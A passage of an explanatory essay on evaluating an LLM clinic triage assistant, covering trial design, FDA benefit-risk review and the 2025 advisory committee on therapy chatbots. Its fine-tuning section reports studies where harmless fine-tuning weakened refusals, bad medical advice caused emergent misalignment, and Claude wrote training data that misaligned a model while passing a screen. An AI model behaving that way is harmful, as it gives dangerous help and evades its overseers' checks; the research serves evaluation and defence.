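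The second row applies when the trial randomises clinicians instead of patients. This is often necessary because clinicians apply what they learn from the product to their other patients. At Penda, for example, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so randomising clinicians requires more patients. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, the trial needs 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times as many patients as one that randomises patients, or 43 clinicians per arm.

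Adding more patients per clinician soon stops helping. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides no more information than 50 independent patients, so the trial needs at least 29 clinicians in each arm. A trial with only ten nurses can't make up for the missing clinicians by running longer.

A trial of serious harm would need 588,000 messages, as many as six clinics like the one in the example receive in a year. Its result would depend on about 47 harmed patients in one arm and 24 in the other, so losing track of a few dozen patients could change the conclusion. Randomising whole clinics would make the trial even larger. With 100,000 messages per clinic, a correlation of only 0.00001 between outcomes in the same clinic would double the number of messages needed. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend their trial after simulations indicated that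 detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What substitute endpoints cost

The company can make the trial about a tenth of the size by counting urgent messages that get too little care, as in the third and fourth rows of the table. This assumes that these delays lead to serious harm equally often in both arms, here in 10% of cases, which may be false. Nurses alone might mostly delay infections that can wait a day, while the assistant might mostly miss strokes described in unusual words. If 20% of the delays with the assistant caused serious harm, halving the number of delays would not reduce harm, but the trial would count as a success.

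The risk is greatest when the product can influence the endpoint directly, as AI Consult could influence the notes that reviewers rated. The choice of rater also matters. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits too, and it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. An LLM may favour notes that resemble LLM advice, but the gap may also reflect that GPT-4.1 rated every visit and the physicians rated only a sample. The FDA acknowledges that confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how large they should be. Innolitics answers that a company could use an error rate scored by an LLM, with clinicians checking a portion. In Korom and colleagues' study, using the LLM's ratings instead of the physicians' would have raised the apparent benefit by about two thirds.

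Mistakes by human raters can also hide a real effect. If raters recognise 70% of treatment errors and wrongly report one in 20% of visits that had none, true error rates of 20% and 16% in the two arms will be measured as 30% and 28%. This halves the difference between the arms, so the trial needs about 8,100 patients per arm instead of 1,450.

Combining several outcomes into one is another way to get more events. The Penda team did this with treatment failure, but still saw it in only about 2% of patients. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, a larger reduction than most clinical tools can achieve. The combined outcome also counted a return visit for a lingering cough the same as a death. A company that uses a substitute or combined endpoint should therefore also report each serious harm separately, even though the numbers will be too small to test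 statistically.

### Updates during the trial

A trial tests one version of the product, and its result may not apply to the next. Suppose an assistant reduces the error rate from 20% to 16%, but halfway through the trial the foundation model's owner updates the model and the assistant stops having any effect. The trial will measure an average error rate of about 18% with the assistant, which is not the rate for either version. With 1,450 patients per arm, the trial's chance of detecting a difference between the arms falls from 80% to about 28%. An update that makes the product dangerous is worse, because good results from the first half can hide the harm.

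The company's own changes cause the same problem. Penda adjusted AI Consult's alerts and rebuilt part of its code during the first month of the earlier study, so Korom and colleagues had good reason to base their main result on the later weeks. In their study of preparation for doctors' visits, Tan and colleagues reported two versions of their agent together because the results were similar, and gave the separate results in an appendix. A company that decides to combine versions only after seeing the data can choose whichever grouping looks best.

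Before recruiting anyone, the company should get the model's owner to agree to keep one version available until the trial ends. It should record which version produced each answer and write down what it will do if an update becomes unavoidable, for example because of a security flaw. Running both arms at the same time also helps, because a flu season or a new clinic rule then affects them equally. If the version does change, the company can analyse the two periods separately, but each period will have too few patients unless the company planned for this.

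Freezing the model for a study means that the results may describe an outdated version by the time they are published. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published in mid-2026. They call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability" and expect newer versions to do better. It is plausible that newer versions will reason better, but less certain that patients' health will improve, because that also depends on whether clinicians act on the advice. Officers fully followed the red alerts in only 195 of 1,000 reviewed cases, although experts had rated 92% of those alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

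## Weighing benefit against risk

Any version of the clinic assistant will prevent some harm and cause some. For a device that goes through De Novo or premarket approval, the FDA decides whether that trade-off is acceptable. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it must weigh "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". Saving the clinic money therefore doesn't count as a benefit, but answering patients sooner may.

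### The FDA's factors

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains what the agency's reviewers consider. They record their reasoning on a worksheet and use no formula or fixed weights. The last column of the table applies the main factors to the clinic assistant.

| Factor | What reviewers consider | For the clinic assistant |
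|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | Change in health, symptoms, function or clinical management | Treating a stroke today instead of next week |
| Probability of benefit | The share of patients who gain, and whether anyone can identify them beforehand | Small, since 2% of messages are urgent and nurses already recognise most of those |
| Duration of benefit | How long it lasts, and whether patients must repeat the treatment | Lifelong for someone who escapes disability |
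| Severity of harm | Serious and lesser events, and their combined effect | Disability after a delay, or a wasted day after a false alarm |
| Probability of harm | The share of intended patients harmed, once or repeatedly | The hazard table's 7 serious harms per 100,000 messages |
| Duration of harm | Temporary, reversible or permanent | Often permanent after a missed stroke |
| Uncertainty | Quality of the studies, and whether they apply to real users | Nurses may check less carefully than they did in the test |
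| Alternatives | How well other care works, and its risks | Nurses reading messages unaided |
| Patient preferences | Which trade-offs patients accept or refuse | How many needless trips they would accept to avoid one missed stroke |
| Risk controls | Warnings, training or a narrower indication | The nurse's approval, and a filter for chest pain |

Reviewers consider the size and probability of a benefit together. A large benefit for a few patients may outweigh the risks, while a small one usually has to reach many patients to do so. The assistant's main benefit is large but reaches few patients, because most people who write to the clinic would have been fine without it.

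The word "probable" excludes benefits and risks that are only theoretical. Isolated case reports generally do not count as valid evidence that a device is safe or effective, although the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. A case report like the one on bromide poisoning could therefore raise doubts about a product, but it could not show how often the product causes harm.

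How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the disease. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, surgeons implant a device in patients with a severe chronic condition for whom every other treatment has failed. About 75% get substantial relief, fewer than 3% have a harmful event after implantation, and 1% die from the operation. The trial followed patients for only a year, so nobody knows how long the relief lasts. The FDA would still be likely to approve the device, partly because most patients surveyed were willing to take the risk. It would surely reject a device for mild headaches with the same figures.

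The guidance treats a risk as unreasonable if no set of reasonable patients would accept it for the probable benefit. This standard is generous, since only some reasonable patients need to accept the risk. The balance can also change over time, because a device that was once the only option for a condition may look worse when a better option exists.

### Europe, ISO 14971 and the 510(k)

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer weighs benefit against risk, and a notified body checks that judgement for devices in class IIa and above. The risks must be acceptable against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The manufacturer must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. An assistant that does better than unaided nurses could therefore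 still fail if a simple filter would have halved the number of strokes it misses.

After dealing with each risk separately, the maker must also judge the overall residual risk under ISO 14971. This means deciding whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable in relation to the benefits of the intended use, using the method and criteria set in its risk management plan. Suppose the maker allows one serious harm a year for each row of its hazard table, and estimates 0.9 for each of 20 rows. Every row passes, but the assistant would cause 18 serious harms a year. Without the overall test, the maker could also make a risk look acceptable by splitting it into several rows.

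A 510(k) instead compares the new device with its predicate. Suppose the predicate under-escalates 6% of urgent messages. A new assistant with the same rate could be equivalent even in clinics where unaided nurses under-escalate only 4%, while one that under-escalates 7% might not be, even where nurses under-escalate 8%. Benefit and risk are still considered when the technology differs, but the comparison is with the older device, not the patient's other options. A mistake in the first determination can therefore carry over to later products, which is one reason the FDA says it considers the balance carefully for De Novo devices. These devices may not need to offer as large a benefit as high-risk ones, but the agency has to understand their risks well enough to control them, which is difficult for a model whose maker cannot list its possible outputs.

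### The clinic assistant's balance

The clinic receives 2,000 urgent messages a year. If nurses working alone give too little care to 8% of them, or 160, and a tenth of these delays cause serious harm, there would be 16 serious harms a year. With the assistant, the estimate from the hazard table was 7.

The assistant also sends more people to urgent care unnecessarily. On a pessimistic assumption, this happens for 10% of the 98,000 non-urgent messages, compared with 5% when nurses work alone, which adds 4,900 visits. If one visit in 10,000 does serious harm, perhaps through an unnecessary drug or procedure, the extra visits cause about 0.5 serious harms a year. The net gain is 16 − 7 − 0.5, or about 8.5 serious harms avoided.

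There are about 575 needless visits for each serious harm avoided. The calculation counts only the rare needless visit that injures someone, and leaves out the lost time, expense and worry of the others. Clinicians alone cannot decide whether avoiding one serious harm justifies that many needless visits. The company could ask patients to choose between services with different numbers of missed emergencies and false alarms. The FDA considers these preferences if a company collects them in a structured, scientific way, and recommends in its guidance that studies cover what patients refuse as well as what they accept.

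The estimate depends on assumptions that the company has measured poorly or not at all. In each row of the table below, only the listed assumptions change.

| Change | Serious harms, nurses alone | Serious harms, with the assistant | Net harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| The model recognises 92% of urgent messages, not 95% | 16 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| The nurse catches none of the model's errors | 16 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
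| Both of these | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| Nurses alone miss 4%, not 8% | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% of delays cause serious harm, not 10% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20% of delays cause serious harm | 32 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| One needless visit in 1,000 does serious harm | 16 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| Nurses wrongly overrule 1% of correct urgent advice | 16 | 9.4 | 6.6 |

The 92% is plausible because it is the lower end of the interval from the test on 300 urgent messages. At that figure, the assistant's net benefit depends entirely on the nurse catching its errors. If she catches none, it does slightly more harm than it prevents.

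### Which evidence to buy next

The sensitivity analysis helps the company decide which studies to fund. A study is worth more if its result could reverse the benefit-risk judgement than if it would only make the estimate more precise.

The company should probably measure the miss rate of nurses working alone first. It has so far only assumed this rate, and if the rate is 4% instead of 8%, almost the whole benefit disappears. Measuring it may take little extra work, because the company already needs about 1,000 real urgent messages for its benchmark, and the clinics' records show what the nurses advised at the time. If the nurses advised too little care in 80 of the 1,000, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 6.5% to 9.8%, and the net gain from about 5.5 to 12. This only works if a panel found the urgent messages by reading every message. If the company searched for messages that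 nurses had marked as urgent, it would have left out the ones they missed.

The same 1,000 messages also give a better estimate of the model's recognition rate. If the model again recognises 95%, the lower end of the interval rises from 92% to about 93.5%. Even then, the assistant would avoid about 2.5 serious harms a year with a nurse who caught none of its errors. Adding 700 test messages could therefore mean that the decision no longer depends on how many errors the nurse catches, which would take a large study with planted errors to measure. The assistant would still cause about 0.5 more harms a year than it prevents if both rates were at the low ends of their intervals, with a nurse miss rate of 6.5% and a model recognition rate of 93.5%, and the nurse caught no errors. It would take some bad luck for all three to be true at once.

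A better estimate of how often delays cause serious harm would greatly change the size of the assistant's benefit, but would not turn it into a loss as long as the rate is the same with and without the assistant. It could become a loss if the assistant's misses are more dangerous than the nurses', but more than 22% of the resulting delays would have to cause serious harm, while the nurses' rate stayed at 10%. Clinicians can check this roughly by reading and comparing the 50 messages the assistant missed and the 80 the nurses missed. This is a better use of resources than a trial with serious harm as its endpoint, which would need 588,000 messages.

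### The FDA's committee on AI therapy

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had to weigh benefit against risk for a hypothetical device. The device is an LLM that imitates conversation with a therapist, and a doctor prescribes it for home use to adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy. In the FDA's example, the patient has refused therapy.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members agreed on several probable benefits, including earlier and wider access to therapy and a way to monitor how patients respond. The risks they discussed included invented content, bias, and missing cues that a human therapist would have noticed. They wanted the prescriber to examine the patient first for other causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic condition, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms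 got worse.

The FDA then asked about removing the safeguards one at a time, by selling the device over the counter to people with a diagnosis, letting it diagnose depression itself, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the approved minutes, records that members considered all of these versions significantly riskier than the prescription device, and the last the riskiest. They would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression. They also thought that trials might need to show that the autonomous device does as well as one with human involvement. On patients aged 21 and under, the committee's chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say", as reported in Craven's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from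 expert panel* (2025).

The minutes record no vote, and the committee did not decide whether the prescription device's benefits outweigh its risks. It could hardly have done so, since there were no trial results, and the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman said this made the benefits very hard to assess. The committee's main contribution was to show how quickly the evidence it wanted increased as clinicians became less involved. Its doubts about autonomous diagnosis concerned the technology of 2025, so they may be out of date for newer models. Its worry that nobody would notice a patient getting worse depends less on the model, so it is less likely to be out of date.

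### Good care or the care patients would get

In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the members disagreed most clearly about what to compare the device with. Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing argued that something is better than nothing, given appropriate controls. The psychiatrist Omer Liran agreed only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

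The best argument for comparing a device with the care patients would actually get is that refusing the device leaves patients on long waiting lists without a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, also warned against expecting perfection, since human therapists do not always provide the best treatment. He said that about half of the patients in a recent survey reported already using LLMs for mental health. For them, the alternative is an unregulated chatbot. Jacobson has an interest in the outcome, but his point seems right. It also makes the test harder to pass in one respect, because a device that does better than a waiting list may be little better than a free chatbot built on a similar model.

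The argument for comparing the device with good care is that if a device only has to be better than neglect, then after approval the worst-served patients will get the weakest products and health systems will have less reason to hire therapists. Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, feared that affluent people would see a person while everyone else got a bot. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked why people with such serious diagnoses were refusing standard care, and objected to filling poorly defined gaps with substitutes.

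Part of this dispute is an empirical question about what care the device's users would otherwise have had. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improve with therapy, 40 with the device and 20 with nothing. For every 100 patients, the device then helps 20 more than no treatment would and 20 fewer than therapy would, so it leaves its users worse off as a group if more than half of them would otherwise have had therapy. Limiting prescriptions to people who have refused therapy may keep that share low, but over-the-counter sale probably would not.

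The measured benefit also depends on what a tool is compared with. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that digital tools help most when people have no other care. But the psychiatrist John Torous was concerned that many of the underlying studies used waiting lists or inactive controls. The neurologist Ray Dorsey wanted a sham instead, such as a basic wellness app with no chatbot. The FDA's milder summary was that waiting lists "may not be ideal". Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, would accept waiting lists for a chatbot meant for people with no treatment, but thought that one meant to replace therapy should be shown to work about as well as therapy.

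Under its guidance, the FDA tends to compare a device with the care that is actually available. If no alternative exists, it may approve a device whose benefit is very small and significantly uncertain, provided the probable benefits still outweigh the probable risks. People could still disagree about whether a therapy is "available" to someone who refuses it or cannot afford it.

The 4% row in the clinic assistant's sensitivity table could describe a well-staffed clinic whose nurses have time to read every message twice. The assistant avoids 8.5 serious harms a year in the ordinary clinic and 0.5 in the well-staffed one. The company should report both figures, because a clinic that could afford more nurses might do better to hire them.

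### Gains for many and severe harm to a few

Dorsey put the number of Americans with major depressive disorder at about 20 million. If all of them used a therapy chatbot and it led to one death per 100,000 users, 200 people would die. If it also prevented two deaths per 100,000, it would save 400. The argument for approving the chatbot is that preventing a death counts as much as causing one, and that those 400 people would die if the FDA refused.

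However, the people who die may not be the ones who were in danger. Someone who would have recovered without help has lost her life for another person's benefit, and small improvements in other people's mood do not compensate her, however many there are. Consent also matters. A patient who chooses the risky implant accepts the danger for a chance of relief, but a suicidal patient may be unable to make that choice about a chatbot, and a patient who writes to the clinic about a heavy arm never chose to use the assistant.

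Torous wanted to assume the worst case, that someone will die after a wrong answer, and make each company prove that its chatbot does not lead to this. No company could fully do that before launch. To put the upper bound on the death rate at one per 100,000 users, it would need about 300,000 users and no deaths. It would be more practical to require companies to identify people at much higher risk than others and exclude them, as Goodman proposed for patients with suicidal thoughts.

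The clinic assistant raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a net figure does not show who is harmed. The 7 patients harmed by delay with the assistant need not be among the 16 harmed without it. Suppose nurses working alone would have recognised the emergency in 4 of the 7. The assistant then spares 13 patients and harms 4 new ones. The total is the same as if it had spared 9 and harmed nobody new, but those 4 have a much stronger complaint than patients who would have been harmed anyway. The company can estimate how many such patients there are by comparing the nurses' errors with the assistant's on the same messages. It may also be able to reduce the number. For instance, nurses could read a message before seeing any advice if it is of a kind they judge better than the assistant does.

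### When one group loses

An average gain can also hide a loss for a whole group. In the earlier example, the model misses 4% of urgent messages from the 90% of patients who write fluent English, and 14% from everyone else. We assume here that nurses working alone miss 8% in both groups, and that they still catch 30% of the model's errors.

| Patients | Urgent messages | Serious harms from delay, nurses alone | With the assistant |
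|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 1,800 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| Limited English | 200 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Supporters of release can argue that holding the assistant back would lead to more than nine additional serious harms a year in the first group while preventing 0.4 in the second. Opponents can answer that patients with limited English often already get worse care, and that a product should not improve the average at their expense.

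The company can avoid this choice by limiting the assistant's indication to the subgroups that benefit, which the FDA's guidance allows if the company can identify them. If nurses handled messages in limited English without the assistant, the total would fall from 7.0 to 6.6, and neither group would be worse off. The clinic would have to keep enough nurses to do this, and someone would have to recognise those messages reliably.

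The judgement is harder when every group benefits but the gap between them widens. Suppose nurses working without the assistant miss 16% of urgent messages written in limited English. The assistant reduces harms in that group from 3.2 to 2.0, but the group's rate of harm rises from twice the other group's to about three and a half times. Withholding the assistant would keep the groups more equal but leave both worse off. It seems better to release it and set a deadline for improving the worse result, although a company has less reason to meet the deadline once it has made the sale.

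### How much uncertainty to accept

During the committee's discussion, the cardiologist Thomas Maddox worried that no company would get through the process, because he and his colleagues kept adding outcomes to measure. He suggested collecting some of them after launch, for example in 10% of cases each year. Similarly, the FDA's guidance lets the agency accept more uncertainty about a new technology that meets an unmet need, especially when patients have few alternatives, and require further studies after approval.

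Delay can also harm patients. If the estimate of 8.5 is right, each year of further study allows 8.5 serious harms at the clinic that the assistant would have prevented. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients, whereas a patient harmed by an approved device can be identified and may sue.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor devices that keep changing. Their argument is stronger for an LLM than for an implant. Harm from bad advice often looks like ordinary illness, so the evidence promised for after approval may never appear. If it does, the product may already run on another model.

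The amount of uncertainty we accept should therefore depend on whether anyone would notice a mistake and could reverse it. The clinic assistant does fairly well on this. A nurse sees every recommendation, and the clinic can switch the software off in a day. The worst combination in the sensitivity table adds 0.5 serious harms a year, while the expected result is 8.5 fewer. Starting in a few clinics would be reasonable once the company has measured the nurses' own miss rate.

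An over-the-counter therapy chatbot does badly on the same test because no clinician monitors the patient. Dorsey wanted it tested first in trials under a clinician's guidance, then backed by years of safety data on thousands of people. Even if 3,000 people used it without a serious event, hundreds of serious events could still occur among the hundreds of thousands he expected to use it.

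## Showing that the claim still holds after fine-tuning

Suppose the clinic assistant has run in a few clinics for six months. Its makers now have 5,000 new messages, each with the advice the nurse finally approved, and they fine-tune the model on them. All their evidence so far is about the previous version. The new version will probably imitate the nurses better, but it may be worse at something the new data hardly cover.

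### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the answers in the training data. For an input x and a target answer of d tokens, y₁ to y_d, the training software usually tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −(1/d) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})]

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the examples in the training data. The same weights also produce the model's warnings about overdoses, its plain English and its answers about rare diseases, so fine-tuning can damage these without increasing the loss.

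Many companies fine-tune with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full grid. A correction of this size can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

Fine-tuning might make the assistant worse at recognising emergencies, because few of the messages in its data are urgent. If 2% of the 5,000 messages are urgent, that is only about 100, of which perhaps 10 come from patients with limited English. The model can lower its average loss by recommending self-care more readily, even if it then misses more emergencies.

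The loss also keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. Raising the probability of a token in the nurse's answer from 90% to 99% cuts that token's loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even if another nurse would have chosen differently. This can damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tested a method that takes smaller steps when the loss is high. It reduced forgetting by 93% on average in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did not fully preserve their calibration.

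### Does medical training improve medical skill?

The fairest test of medical fine-tuning is to compare a medical model with the general model its developers started from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for ten medical LLMs, most of them further trained on medical text such as research articles. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%, with no significant difference in the rest.

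Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits the medical model may handicap the general one. They also tested whether each difference could be due to chance. In the original reports on seven families of medical LLMs, the developers had compared only four with the general model and had not tested any of the differences for significance.

Those models are now old, but newer comparisons are also mixed. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical questions and answers. All six improved on HealthBench, and the largest, Apertus-70B, rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. Emergency referrals were among the topics with the largest gains, at 20 to 25 points.

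However, the fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, which can meet more of a rubric's criteria. Adjusting for length cut Apertus-70B's gain from 9.9 points to 4.6 and turned two other models' gains into significant losses. On IFEval, a general test of following instructions, four of the six models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points. Such a loss could be serious for the clinic assistant, which relies on written instructions to keep its replies short and within the claim.

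*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, shows that the result can depend on the type of task. The medical model Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its general counterpart on the suite's "Verified" tasks (a win rate of 0.598 against 0.603) but better on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). An earlier model, Baichuan-M2, beat its base model, but only Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering, so the medical data may not explain the difference.

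### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can partly undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most had received LoRA training on 1,600 examples from one of five ordinary datasets. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on general instructions it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

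Fine-tuning on general instructions or coding examples usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on medical exam questions changed refusal rates by only a few points. That small change offers limited reassurance about the clinic assistant, whose training data are written exchanges with patients. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A company that repeated only the medical exam after fine-tuning would have missed the drop in refusals.

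Safety after fine-tuning also depends on chance. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices in training. The rate of harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points across the three runs, and in one case by 26. Good results from one run may therefore not hold for another run on the same data, so the company has to test the exact weights it will release.

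The same study partly explains why refusals weaken. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. Just before the answer began, the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. The models' internal activity evidently still distinguished harmful requests, but this had less effect on what they wrote. Asking a fine-tuned model to label messages as dangerous is therefore a poor substitute for reading its replies to them.

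Several studies have compared medical models with general ones on specifically medical dangers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 high-risk questions on subjects such as overdose, drug interactions and covert poisoning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) uses Japanese conversations that pressure the model over several turns.

| General model | Medical version | Measure | General | Medical |
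|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | Unsafe answers (Li and colleagues) | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | Unsafe answers (Li and colleagues) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | Safety score, higher is safer (*JMedEthicBench*) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B | Safety score, higher is safer (*JMedEthicBench*) | 6.40 | 4.85 |

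The effect of medical training on safety varies, since the two medical versions of the same model in the first two rows differ more than twelvefold. The questions were deliberately dangerous, so 61.2% is not the rate an ordinary patient would encounter.

Results can reverse between tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical families were less safe. The most likely explanation is that controlling a robot and answering questions about poisons test different behaviours. Whatever the reason, the makers of the clinic assistant can't rely on a safety score published for a different task.

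Developers can repair some of the damage, but the repair is another change that needs testing. In the *SafeTune* case, a mild correction to the weights raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left the exam score at 50.0%. In a separate run, the same kind of correction at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%.

### Bad advice in the training data

A model fine-tuned on incorrect medical advice may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), harmless versions of the same data do not have a comparable effect, so the cause is the bad advice, not fine-tuning itself.

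*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how far misalignment spread in a model deliberately trained on bad medical advice. When asked 168 questions from outside the training domain, eight times each, the model gave 360 misaligned answers out of 1,344 (26.8%). Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggests that this happens because becoming generally harmful fits the bad examples with a lower loss than becoming harmful on only one subject. Training can produce the narrower result if it also penalises changes in the model's other answers.

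It seems to take a lot of incorrect fine-tuning data to make a model give misaligned answers. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared only once the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But an internal signal linked to misalignment became active at 5%, when the behavioural tests still gave a misalignment score of zero.

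Few companies would knowingly use data that bad, but real medical replies can be worse than their origin suggests. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, a common training set. Only 27.68% scored in the two safest of five levels. Knowing that a doctor wrote the replies is therefore not enough quality control, either for this dataset or for the clinic's old messages. The ratings don't mean that models trained on these data will become generally harmful, because they cover faults such as overconfident diagnosis, which is much milder than deliberately false advice.

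Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 of the replies, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the results. An algorithm then picked further examples that helped a model do well on the reviewed ones. The final training minimised

ρ × (loss on the safety data) + (1 − ρ) × (loss on ordinary medical data)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the safety data count. With two different base models, this produced 4.64 and 3.00 percentage points more safe answers than the best competing method. Changing ρ traded safety against medical skill, which Shi and colleagues could see only because they measured the two on separate benchmarks.

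Training on good data can also reverse emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, 35 training steps on correct health information left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. That figure may be too optimistic, because *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which later harmless training hid the misbehaviour from general tests, but prompts resembling the original bad data still brought it out. A company that finds bad replies in its data should therefore keep them as a guide to what to test, even after retraining the model without them.

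### Poisoned data and the limits of screening

Someone may also poison training data by deliberately adding false information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of an LLM's training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A filter that checked the model's answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

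This is mainly a danger in the foundation model's data. In a set of 5,000 messages, 0.001% would be a twentieth of one message, so an attacker would need a much larger share. The makers of the clinic assistant can also read all 5,000 messages, but not the foundation model's data.

Reading the data may not be enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing an automated screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the screen, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outside attacker would rarely have that advantage, and a clinic's messages contain little fiction. Still,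 the experiment shows that a dataset can pass a screen and produce a misaligned model, so the company has to test the model as well as the data.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The research above compares medical models with general ones, but the company needs to compare the new version of its finished product with the version it has already validated. The same applies when the foundation model's owner makes the change. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

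A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Freeze the old version, including its weights, instructions, filters and retrieval documents, so that the company can still run it. If another firm hosts the model, this needs a contract.
2. List the sub-claims that the change could affect. After fine-tuning, that means every sub-claim that depends on what the model writes, including those the new data have nothing to do with.
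3. Set a non-inferiority margin for each of them before seeing any results, based on the harm it would allow. At the clinic, one more point of under-escalation means 20 more missed urgent messages a year and, by the hazard table, about 1.4 more serious harms.
4. Run both versions on the same cases, with enough urgent messages, out-of-scope messages, dangerous requests and messages from each patient group to judge each separately. The people who train the model must not have seen the cases used for the final comparison.
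5. Repeat the runs, and compare the old version with itself. If its answers change from right to wrong or back on 50 of 1,000 cases between two runs, a similar number of changes in the new version may be due to chance. With several runs per case, the company can compare each version's share of right answers on that case.
6. Have clinicians review every case in which the advice changed, without telling them which version wrote which reply. They should also read a sample of unchanged cases, because the level of care may be the same while the written reason has become worse.
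7. Decide which studies with users or patients to repeat.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the company runs both versions on 1,000 cases, 100 of them urgent, and has set separate margins of 2 percentage points for the overall result and for the urgent cases.

| | Both right | New version fixes an error | New version makes a new error | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 870 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
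| The 100 urgent cases | 86 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

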